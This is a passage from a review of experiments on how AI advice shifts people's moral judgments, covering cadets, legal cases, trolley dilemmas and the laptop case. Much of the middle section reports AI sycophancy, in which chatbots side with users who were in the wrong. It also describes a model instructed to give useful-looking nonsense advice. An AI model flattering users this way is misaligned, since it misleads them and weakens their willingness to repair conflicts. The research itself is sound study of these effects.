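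The direction of those changes suggests the opposite. In the whole sample, 19 cadets made a final choice that protected civilians more than their first choice, and only one made a final choice that protected them less. At least 13 of the 14 "lasting" changes must therefore have gone past the cadet's first choice, toward the second recommendation. At most one cadet kept any of the shift that the utilitarian advice had produced.

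The researchers call the return a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with someone else's. The overshoot doesn't fit that explanation well, because people who were only returning to their own view would stop when they reached it. It fits better with cadets complying with the assistant's latest recommendation. Six cadets who had not moved after the first recommendation also moved after the second, and every change at that stage was toward protecting civilians.

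Compliance is also an imperfect explanation, however, because statements that cadets were simply following the assistant never exceeded 8% of the written explanations. The cadets' reasons changed along with their choices. After the first recommendation, 29 cadets mentioned minimising deaths or completing the mission and 20 mentioned protecting civilians. After the second, the numbers were 17 and 35. Some cadets also remembered their original choice, and one explained a final choice by writing, "This was my original answer."

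The second recommendation may have been more persuasive to these cadets, who had some training in ethical decision-making. The typical cadet had also leaned toward protecting civilians before hearing any advice. Since everyone received the two recommendations in the same order, the study cannot separate the effect of coming last from the effect of recommending what most cadets already preferred. Cadets may also have had good reasons to change their minds twice. For example, a cadet who had not thought about total deaths might switch when the assistant raised them, then switch back when it pointed out who would die.

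Reversing the order for half the cadets, or showing another group both recommendations at once, would have helped to separate these explanations. *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) had already included a group that saw both sides, in experiments without AI. After a first decision in a moral dilemma, participants considered reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both.

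### The message and its source in legal cases

Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, measured smaller shifts in support. They used two legal cases, one about granting a prisoner parole and one about accepting an insanity plea, in which either decision was defensible. In their first experiment, 196 people rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again. The arguments were fixed in advance, and only the advisor's label differed between the AI and human versions.

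The effect of the message is the gap in how support changed between people who read an argument in favour and people who read one against. In the parole case, support rose by 5.1 points after the argument for parole and fell by 8.9 after the argument against, a gap of 14 points. In the insanity case, it rose by 8.8 points and fell by 7.3, a gap of about 16.

Aydin and Malle detected no difference in that gap between advisors labeled as AI and advisors labeled as human. For parole, the data were four times as likely if the label made no difference as if it did. For the insanity plea, they were only twice as likely, which the researchers treat as inconclusive. People did approve of the AI less than of the human, by 8 points in one case and 10 in the other, but their approval was unrelated to how far their judgments had moved.

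In a second experiment, 211 new participants each considered one case and heard opposing arguments from the AI and the human, in random order, rating their support after each. Again, the label made no detectable difference to persuasion. This time the data favoured "no difference" by about six to one in both cases, even though participants had much less moral trust in the AI (2.5 out of 5, against 3.5 for the human).

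This experiment also bears on the puzzle about the cadets. After people heard the second argument, the gap between "for" and "against", measured from where they began, was 7 points for parole and 10 for the insanity plea, about half as large as when people heard only one argument. If people simply went along with the latest message, the gap should have been just as large in both cases. The smaller gap is roughly what one would expect if the two arguments were equally persuasive and the earlier one still counted after people heard the later one. The comparison is between separate samples, so it is only suggestive. Strangers reading about a court case also have less reason to oblige an advisor than cadets who have worked with one for three months.

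### Which rates can be compared

The footbridge dilemma allows the closest comparison between studies. Across both first choices, 11% of Wolff's participants switched sides when the advice contradicted them, while 37% did so after a ChatGPT counterargument in Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. The arguments, countries, participants' ages and answer scales all differed, so it is impossible to tell which difference produced the gap. Neither study had a group that answered twice without advice.

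*How stable are moral judgments* found that 10% of participants reversed their footbridge judgment after about a week without any advice. This is close to Wolff's 11%, but a reversal rate measured over a week can't replace one from a no-advice group that answers again within minutes. A single no-advice rate also wouldn't apply to every dilemma, because the share of reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas in that study.

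The cadets' 48% includes any change among five options, even a single step, while Wolff counted only people who switched to the other side. People often make small changes on a graded scale even without advice, so the best evidence that the assistant influenced the cadets is that their changes were overwhelmingly toward its advice both times.

Switch rates from non-moral tasks are even harder to compare with these, because such tasks usually have a correct answer that the AI might know. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched 43% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. Experiments that give the advice first yield no reversal rate, because participants have not yet made a decision to reverse. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues had 165 people answer moral dilemmas, some after hearing what they took to be an AI's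 answers, and compared them with a control group.

Aydin and Malle report their results in points, and their averages mix people whom the argument contradicted with people whom it validated. Converting points into a switch rate requires knowing how many people started near the midpoint. Suppose that support for parole followed a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 28, close to what the researchers found. If advice moved everyone it contradicted by 8 points, about 22% of those people would cross the midpoint. If most people had instead started near the ends of the scale, the same shift would reverse hardly any decisions.

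## What does validation do to a moral position?

Validating advice hardly ever changes which option a person chooses. In Wolff's model, people had at least a 93% chance of keeping a validated decision in an everyday dilemma. The contrast with contradiction is even sharper in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where participants switched in 42.9% of cases when an AI disagreed with their first answer and in 0.68% when it agreed. If validation matters, it must affect something other than the choice, such as how certain people feel, how much they consider the other side, or what they do next.

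### Less attention to advice that agrees

The experiment behind those last two figures gives the clearest evidence on attention, although its task was not moral. Each of the 283 participants looked at the records of 15 university students, including grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Most also saw the suggestion explained through highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The researchers kept the AI's accuracy at 73% so that it would sometimes be wrong.

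When the AI agreed with them, participants spent about half as long (54%) on their final answer as when it disagreed, after adjusting for the format of the explanation and the time they had spent on their first answer. To test attention, the researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one of the explanations, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them, and the explanation was about the student who was easiest to judge. The result therefore shows how little people read of an explanation that agrees with them, but not how many would have missed the instruction in one that disagreed. The difference in time is better evidence that agreement itself reduces attention.

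People can reasonably skim an AI's explanation when the AI agrees with them. Participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, the answers on which they and the AI agreed would be right about 84% of the time, so they would have less to gain from reading further. But people who skip the explanation cannot notice when the AI agrees with them for bad reasons. The 84% estimate also assumes that the AI made its prediction without knowing the participant's. A chatbot given the user's side of a story first may agree because of how the user told it.

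### Quarrels in which the AI takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or approve of the user regardless of merit. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) examines how sycophancy affects people who have quarrelled with someone. The researchers first tested eleven language models, in 2025, on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

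One person, for example, asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the top-voted human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

For two of their three experiments, Cheng and colleagues chose four posts on which GPT-4o had sided with the poster against the forum. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they used GPT-4o's original reply as the sycophantic advice. They then had GPT-4o rewrite that reply to reach the opposite verdict, using the human commenter's arguments but keeping the original style.

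Participants imagined that they were the author, read one of the two replies, and wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. They then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict.

In the third experiment, participants each had a live, eight-round conversation with GPT-4o about a real conflict of their own. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four types, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. After an attention check, 800 remained. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to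 treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received approval and those who received disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7. The brackets show that difference as a percentage of the disapproval group's average rating.

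| Experiment | Participants | Advice | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | Written in advance | +2.04 (62%) | -1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, AI or human label | 801 | Written in advance | +1.53 (43%) | -1.03 (21%) |
| Participant's own quarrel | 800 | Live conversation | +1.04 (25%) | -0.49 (10%) |

The 28% fall is in people's average rating of their willingness to make amends, which was about 3.7 instead of 5.2. It does not mean that 28% fewer people were willing. The percentages also depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. If it had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have produced a fall of about 35%, and the 62% rise in the belief of being right would have been nearly 90%. Differences in points would be the same on either scale. Measured that way, the effect on people's own quarrels was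 a third to a half as large as the largest effect on imagined ones. This is unsurprising, because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them.

Participants' messages to the other person showed the same pattern as their ratings. Of those who had read disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving advice. Writing an apology is closer to a real apology than ticking a box, but these participants were writing as someone they had only imagined being.

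The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kept people's attention on themselves, which may be why they became less willing to repair the conflict. But a reply that finds fault with the user will naturally discuss whoever the user has hurt, so the replies differed both in their verdict and in how much they discussed the other person. Testing replies that approved of the user's behaviour but described how the other person probably felt would help to separate the two effects.

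Participants rated the approving advice 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its source more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They described the AI as "objective" or "fair" about equally often whether or not it sided with them. Neither a warm, informal style nor being told that a person had written the advice had a detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

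### Approval, or the absence of criticism?

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and asked for ratings only after the advice. Approval, disapproval, or both could therefore have caused the one-point gap in how strongly people believed they were right after the live conversations.

The paper acknowledges that the study lacked a neutral comparison, because people often took replies intended as neutral to be implicit approval. This is a difficulty for any experiment of this kind, since someone who describes a quarrel and receives only practical suggestions may well conclude that they did nothing wrong.

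It is also unclear how many participants had their own opinion validated. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some people probably felt guilty before the conversation began. If the AI told these people they had been justified, it approved of their actions but contradicted their own judgment of them. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the AI talking people out of their guilt, rather than making them surer of a view they already held.

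In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, compared three versions of GPT-4o in live conversations held between January and April 2026. A sycophantic version supported the user's views, a challenging version questioned them, and a neutral version presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to be approving even without instructions, the researchers had the model revise each neutral reply to remove any affirming language.

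Their longest study randomly assigned people to one of these versions or to no AI conversations, and analysed data from 1,364 US adults. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The suggested topics involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

People who talked to the sycophantic version felt more certain of their perspective than people who talked to the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral version. This suggests that challenge lowered certainty and affirmation added little to it. Comparison with the group that had no AI conversations cannot confirm this, because that group only completed surveys at the beginning and end of the three weeks. The neutral and sycophantic conversations may both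 have made people more certain than they would have been otherwise.

In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a single conversation with the sycophantic version, rather than the neutral one, made people blame the other party in a conflict more or consider that party's perspective less. They found neither effect, which counts against the idea that approval by itself turns people's attention away from the other side. If the researchers split the sample evenly between two versions, the margin of error would be about 0.12 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small effect but not a large one.

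Affirmation did have other effects, even compared with the neutral version. In a further experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). A friend might have pointed out what the AI left out, so approval could keep people from hearing the other side without making them less willing to consider it.

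Participants in the three-week study also reported stronger intentions to act on advice from the sycophantic version than from the neutral one, and the sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Validation could therefore affect what people do without making them more certain, if it makes them more willing to follow the advice that comes with it.

When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who preferred another version to say it had given the most useful advice.

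### Does validation make positions more extreme?

To show that validation entrenches a position, researchers need to know where people started and where they would have ended up without it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that met both requirements, with 3,285 people in total, on political issues with a strong moral side, such as abortion and gun control. In the first, according to the news report *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short live conversation with GPT-4o. The AI validated their view, challenged it, or had no special instructions. In a control group, it chatted with them about owning cats and dogs.

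*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), a review of recent studies, reports that a validating chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points compared with a control conversation, while a challenging one lowered it by 2.28 points. Validation therefore accounted for only a little over half of the roughly 5-point gap between the two chatbots. Without the control, readers might have attributed the whole gap to sycophancy. Validation also raised certainty by about 4 points. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

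The third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of approval and information separately. Validating chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than challenging ones did when the chatbots offered facts, but the researchers found no such difference when they only agreed or disagreed. Approval made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided selection of facts changed people's attitudes. This may explain why approving replies that leave out the other person could affect people in a quarrel, even if approval alone would not.

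Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also recorded opinions and confidence before and after live conversations, using the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Their 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no added instructions.

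| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No added instructions | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People's opinions did not strengthen more often after talking with a more sycophantic model than with the ordinary one. Those who talked with the version least inclined to agree lost confidence almost four times as often as those who talked with the ordinary version. The evidence that lost confidence differed across all four versions is weaker, because the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = .056). Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. Without a group that had no conversation, it is impossible to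 tell whether the AI caused that rise or whether people simply feel surer after spending a few minutes on a topic.

On standard tests of agreement with users' stated opinions, the ordinary version sided with the user 72% to 80% of the time. An even-handed model would do so about half the time, so the ordinary version is not a neutral baseline either. Naveed and Fain's results therefore show that adding sycophancy to an already agreeable model had little effect. They leave open what effect the original agreeableness had.

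The strongest evidence against entrenchment comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In March 2026, 1,510 US adults were each given ten decisions from a set of 30. Eight of the 30 had a moral element, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted live with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes before deciding. The chat usually began with a message that told the AI their leaning.

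The AI was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the way the person was leaning. Yet the conversations brought people's decisions closer together. Without AI, the final decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary AI, the gap was about a fifth smaller (0.22 standard deviations). Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because it would also have affected the people who had no conversation.

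The sycophantic AI did not push people further apart, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would. This is probably because more than a third of the considerations it raised still went against the person's leaning, and some of these were new to the person or worth a second thought. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, even though their decisions had become less extreme. A rise in confidence after talking to an AI therefore does not by itself show that the AI entrenched anyone's view.

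Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version of the AI instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the gap no longer narrowed. But it did not become wider than it was without AI, and the 95% interval excludes any widening of more than about 0.04 standard deviations. Sycophancy cancelled the moderating effect of a more balanced conversation. Someone who compared only the two versions of the AI, without the no-AI group, might have wrongly concluded that sycophancy drives people apart.

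The moral decisions did not differ significantly from the others. But deciding how much money to send to a stranger is unlike defending one's part in a quarrel. These participants had indicated a leaning only a moment earlier and had no past behaviour to justify. The AI also had the full description of the decision, so it could raise points against the person's leaning. In a quarrel, it has only what one of the two people chose to tell it. Nobody has run the same experiment on real quarrels, with a rating, taken before the conversation, of who was right and a comparison group that has no conversation.

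### When approval is warranted

Some people who ask an AI whether they were in the wrong were not, and telling them so is good advice. In the imagined quarrels that Cheng and colleagues used, the AI's approval contradicted the forum's verdict and was mistaken by that standard. The live conversations had no such standard because nobody heard from the other person, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may not have been in the wrong.

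Users disagree about the value of an AI's approval. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people react to ChatGPT's agreeableness, found that some users described benefits to their mental health and compared the AI's approach to established principles of psychotherapy. Others thought ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Some worried that people who are always told they are right may feel justified in cutting off friends and relatives.

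An AI's approval is weaker evidence that a person was right when the AI also approves of many people who were wrong. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that they were right or wrong in a quarrel, and asks an AI that approves of 90% of people who were right. If it also approves of 51% of people who were wrong, the rate Cheng and colleagues found, its approval should raise the person's estimate of having been right from 50% to only about 64%. If it approved of just 10% of people who were wrong, the estimate should rise to 90%. Approval from an AI that approves of everyone should not change the estimate.

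Naveed and Fain tested how informative an AI's approval is by giving it both sides of the same conflict, using 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts. GPT-5.4-mini without added instructions told both people that they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of pairs. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 62.7%, and even the version instructed to put accuracy first did so in 19.4%. Clearing both people is not always a mistake, because sometimes neither is at fault.

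The problem persists in newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other language models, including the leading ones available in September 2026. Every model's replies contained more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

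## Do people respond to the AI's reasons or to its recommendation?

When an AI sides with almost everyone, its agreement is little evidence that a person was right, but its argument may still be good. The harm done by its agreeableness therefore depends on whether people respond to its reasons or to its recommendation. Suppose ChatGPT advises someone to break the promise to the uncle and sell the laptop online. That person might change their mind because they realize the extra $100 would pay for a course, or simply because ChatGPT recommended selling.

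People defer to ChatGPT when they adopt a view because ChatGPT recommended it, rather than because they find its reasons good. Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. People who hear from a physicist that matter has more than four phases usually believe it because the physicist seems to know and they have no way of checking. But if a friend points out that an expensive mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat, paved commute, the buyer can see that this is true without trusting the friend's taste in bikes.

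Many changes of mind combine the two. The buyer may give up the bike partly because of the argument and partly because the friend is usually right. Landes and colleagues count this as deference if the friend's word has considerable influence, even when the argument has some too. Experiments can therefore only estimate how much each contributes.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can't directly observe why a person changed their mind, so they vary one factor and see whether the advice's effect changes. They can give the same advice but change the advisor's record, or give the same recommendation with different reasons.

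| What the researchers vary | If people defer to advisors they trust | If the reasons convince people |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's record | A good record makes the advice more persuasive | The record makes no difference, because the reasons are the same |
| The reasons | A bare recommendation persuades as well as a reasoned one | Good reasons persuade more than none |

These predictions are not perfectly opposed, because reasons can also serve as a sign of competence. A reader might skim four fluent sentences, conclude that the AI knows what it is talking about, and defer to it. Advice with good reasons would then persuade more people than advice without reasons, even if the reasons themselves convinced nobody. Finding that good reasons add nothing is therefore more informative than finding that they help.

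### An advisor with an absurd record

In their preregistered second study, Landes and colleagues let 490 UK residents form an opinion of the AI before it advised them. Participants first judged either the laptop case or one about a used car. They then typed two questions of their own about problems someone might face, and GPT-4o answered them live under the name AdviceAI. They also read its advice on one of the filler dilemmas.

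The researchers had instructed the model to be very useful to some participants and to give the others advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all". One participant in the second group asked how to handle a group project when teammates aren't doing their share. AdviceAI recommended "daily interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plant.

Everyone then returned to the original dilemma and read either altruistic or egoistic advice about it, which was always sensible. The researchers reused the prewritten texts from the first study and presented them as AdviceAI's, so only the record came from live conversation.

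After their two questions, people who had used the useful version rated its advice at 38 on a scale from -50 to 50, while those who had used the absurd version rated it at -33. Yet the absurd version was no less persuasive. Altruistic and egoistic advice moved answers about 24 points apart on the 100-point slider among people who had used the useful version, and about 29 points apart among those who had used the absurd one. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published model, runs from 15 points in favour of the absurd version to 5 in favour of the useful one, so a good record might have added a little to the advice's effect, but not much.

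The test was weaker than the first ratings suggest, because people revised their opinion of AdviceAI as soon as it gave sensible advice. Those who had used the absurd version then rated its quality at about 1, up from -33, so they may have stopped thinking of it as hopeless before they gave their second answer. Their rating was still 30 points below the other group's, so the two groups' answers should have differed if people were deferring to advisors that had earned their trust. AdviceAI's earlier advice was also about practical problems, and people might be slower to trust an AI again after it had given them terrible moral advice.

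An experiment in which the final advice is always sensible cannot show whether the reasons in the advice persuaded people. Landes and colleagues point out that people may instead look at the advice itself for signs of quality, find it sensible, and defer.

### Good reasons, no reasons and sentient laptops

The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants, again from the UK, first used the useful version of AdviceAI. They then read one of three forms of advice to choose the egoistic option, which were again written in advance by GPT-4o. The first gave the same reasons as before. The second gave a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long.

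The third gave absurd reasons. In the laptop case, it recommended the online sale because "laptops are known to become sentient" and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200. It also cited a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels".

Participants who read only the recommendation moved about 7 points toward the egoistic option. Those who read good reasons moved about 10 points, calculated from the published averages, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Both shifts were small. The groups started at an average of 25 on the altruistic side, so they moved roughly a tenth of the distance to the egoistic end of the scale. Participants who read absurd reasons moved about 7 points toward the altruistic option.

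Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a "seems good enough" rule of thumb. People check that a reply contains nothing obviously wrong, then follow its recommendation, much as a programmer might run AI-written code that looks fine without working out how it functions. This accounts for the results of both studies, in which later advice on the laptop was less persuasive after nonsense about the laptop but not after nonsense about potted plants.

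The study shows that people will revise a moral decision without being given an argument, but its evidence that good reasons add nothing is weaker than its conclusion suggests. The 95% interval for the extra effect of good reasons runs from about -1 to 7 points. At the upper end, good reasons would have doubled the effect of the bare recommendation.

Participants thought the reasons mattered. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink their answer and raised points they had not considered. Participants largely rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation alone was a reason to change their minds. Participants in all three groups were equally likely to say they would have given the same answer anyway, although the groups' answers had shifted in different directions.

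### An argument for pushing the man

A larger experiment found the same with the footbridge dilemma. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, the advice-first follow-up to the original ChatGPT study, reused two of ChatGPT's answers from that study, one for pushing the man and one against. Some participants read the whole answer, while others read only the sentence containing the recommendation.

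| Source named | Argument included | Approved of pushing after advice for it | Approved of pushing after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

If anything, the advice had less effect when it came with an argument. Averaged over the two sources, the argument reduced the gap by 6 or 7 points, with an approximate 95% interval from a reduction of 16 points to an increase of 3. Even an increase of 3 points would be small next to a gap of more than 50. This evidence is stronger than the laptop study's, and it covers advice in both directions. Like the original study, however, it includes only people who passed the questions about the advisor and its advice.

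As in the laptop study, people thought better of advice that included reasons. They rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 out of 6 with an argument and 3.29 without one, and an argument raised their ratings of the human advisor's advice by about as much. But it did not make the advice more influential.

Because of this result, the researchers think people follow advice as a "cheap" way out of a dilemma. The published version of the paper, *Justification optional* (2026), suggests more cautiously that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape". Wolff similarly describes adopting AI advice as a way to save effort.

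None of these studies measured discomfort or relief. If people follow advice to escape a dilemma, those who find the dilemma hardest should follow the advice most, but the experiment did not test this. The explanation also fits the laptop study poorly, because participants had already answered before AdviceAI recommended anything and so had no unresolved choice to escape. For many of them, the recommendation reopened a question they had settled. Saving effort is a better explanation there, although keeping the first answer would have taken even less effort.

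### Readers may supply the reasons themselves

A recommendation given without reasons can change someone's mind even if they don't defer to the AI. Suppose a person immediately decides to keep the promise and gives little thought to the money. AdviceAI then recommends the online sale. This prompts the person to think about what $100 would buy, and they decide that the money matters more than they had assumed. They then change their mind for a reason they consider good.

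The dilemmas already contain the main considerations. The laptop case gives both prices, and the footbridge case states that one death would prevent five. An argument that repeats these facts at greater length gives readers little new information. Advice with good reasons and advice without reasons would then have similar effects, even if everyone weighed reasons carefully. Facts seemed to matter more in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where chatbots could offer facts that people might not have known.

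The "no reasons" text also contained some reasoning. It recommended the choice "where you sell the laptop for more money", which names the main advantage of selling online. It then restated the dilemma, ending with the chance of getting $300. It mentioned the agreement between the owner and the uncle, but not trust or keeping one's word. Participants in this group may therefore have read a short version of the egoistic argument.

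This matters more because the third study tested only egoistic advice. The researchers chose it because it had moved people further in the second study. Few people need an explanation of why more money is attractive, but the value of a reputation for reliability may be less obvious to someone about to sell. Reasons could therefore add more to altruistic advice than they did to egoistic advice.

The "good" reasons may not have seemed very good to readers, either. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of egoistic advice at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. Those ratings covered six dilemmas, including the two in the later studies. A fairer test of whether good reasons persuade would use reasons that readers consider good.

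The footbridge experiment answers part of this objection. One of its arguments was against pushing the man, the side most people favour, and it made no detectable difference. But people who already agree with a conclusion have little room to move toward it, so even an excellent argument might not have shown an effect.

Researchers could test whether people defer to the AI or act on reasons they think of themselves by asking another group to think again about the online sale, without recommending it. If this changed people's decisions as much as AdviceAI's recommendation did, attention would be enough to explain the result. Researchers could also tell some participants that a coin toss had determined the recommendation. People who defer should then ignore it, because it isn't an advisor's view, but it would still draw their attention to the option.

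It would also help to give people reasons without any recommendation. Stanley and colleagues did this in experiments without AI, and their title, *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, summarises their conclusion. This finding supports the view that arguments have little effect on moral decisions, but not the view that people defer instead.

### Why did the absurd reasons backfire?

If people simply deferred to the AI, they would have moved toward the egoistic option however silly the argument. Instead they moved away from it, so they must have been paying some attention to the reasons. Landes and colleagues did not predict this reversal in their preregistration, and they advise caution about it.

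Participants may have treated the squirrels as evidence about the option, reasoning that if this was the best case anyone could make for selling online, the case must be weak. They may also have wanted to distance themselves from a ridiculous text, or to show the researchers that they had noticed it. They believed they were helping to rate AdviceAI, so marking down a nonsensical reply was part of their task.

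Without a no-advice group, the size of the reversal is uncertain. If people drift toward the altruistic option even without advice, that drift could account for some or all of the 7 points. The bare recommendation would then have been more influential than it looks, since it would have had to overcome the same drift. Such drift need not involve reasons. Rehren (2020), in a Duke University thesis on the stability of moral judgments, found that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain why people's judgments changed over time.

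Drift should have affected all three groups equally, so it should not explain the differences between them. People given absurd reasons ended up about 14 points further from the egoistic option than people given no reasons, while people given good reasons ended up only about 3 points closer to it. The "good enough" account predicts this asymmetry, but it would also arise if people already had the good reasons in mind and only the bad ones were new to them.

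### What a quick check lets through

If people only check that advice is good enough, it matters which faults they catch. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with an image, an AI's verdict and the reasoning behind it. GPT-4V had written the reasoning in advance. The researchers left some of it intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail not in the scenario.

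| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.38 |

Contradictions and inventions reduced agreement by 0.7 to 0.8 points, while missing steps reduced it by only 0.2. People mostly objected to faulty statements and overlooked omissions. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors but had no detectable effect on their agreement.

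These participants were probably more alert than ordinary users, because the researchers asked them about errors before asking whether they agreed. They also made no decision before seeing the AI's, so the study shows how errors affect agreement with a verdict, but not how they affect a change of mind. Its results suggest that advice on the laptop could leave out the uncle's feelings without losing support, but would lose some if it included an invented second uncle.

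Tamura and colleagues also suggest that people evaluate outside arguments with a mental shortcut. They had expected ChatGPT's counterarguments to change more minds about the lever than about the footbridge, because they thought emotion influenced footbridge judgments more strongly. Instead, 32% of participants reversed their judgment about the lever and 37% about the footbridge, a difference that was not significant. A shortcut that ignores the details of a dilemma would produce similar rates, but so would two equally good arguments.

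### An experiment in which reasons seemed to matter

Venerina and colleagues report the opposite result. Their participants judged 18 dilemmas resembling the trolley problem, answering aloud after hearing what they believed was an AI. In fact, a researcher was playing recordings of a synthetic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, the voice gave an answer that went against generally accepted moral norms. One group heard only the answers, while another also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to the number of lives saved.

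According to the researchers, the group that heard the AI's reasons conformed 0.8 standard deviations more than the group that heard only its answers. This is a large difference, although each group had only about 40 people. A third group heard six people on a video call unanimously give the same answers, and conformed about as much as the group that heard reasons.

The measure of conformity is hard to interpret, however. The researchers measured how far people's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, and they treat a smaller distance as more conformity. But they also write that the predicted answers came from a control group that heard no AI, and that the recordings contradicted that group's answers. If so, a smaller distance would mean that people had resisted the AI, and giving reasons would have made the AI less influential. The researchers may only have described the measure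 badly, but the direction of their main result is in doubt until they clarify it.

Their interviews do support the researchers' interpretation. People who heard only the AI's answers tended to assume that it was wrong or not fully trained, and one called it "a soulless machine". People who heard reasons thought it knew more about ethics. One of them, by their own account, responded to a reason. This person had considered an action categorically wrong, but began to see the case as ambiguous when the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position.

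The experiment also compared what people said aloud with what they wrote on a private form. The two differed in 56% of answers in the group that heard other people, but in only 2.6% of answers in the group that heard the AI's reasons. People therefore seem to have agreed with the human majority only in public, while those who followed the AI seem to have believed what they said. But they could have believed it because they deferred to the AI, as someone might defer to a physicist about the phases of matter, rather than because its reasons convinced them.

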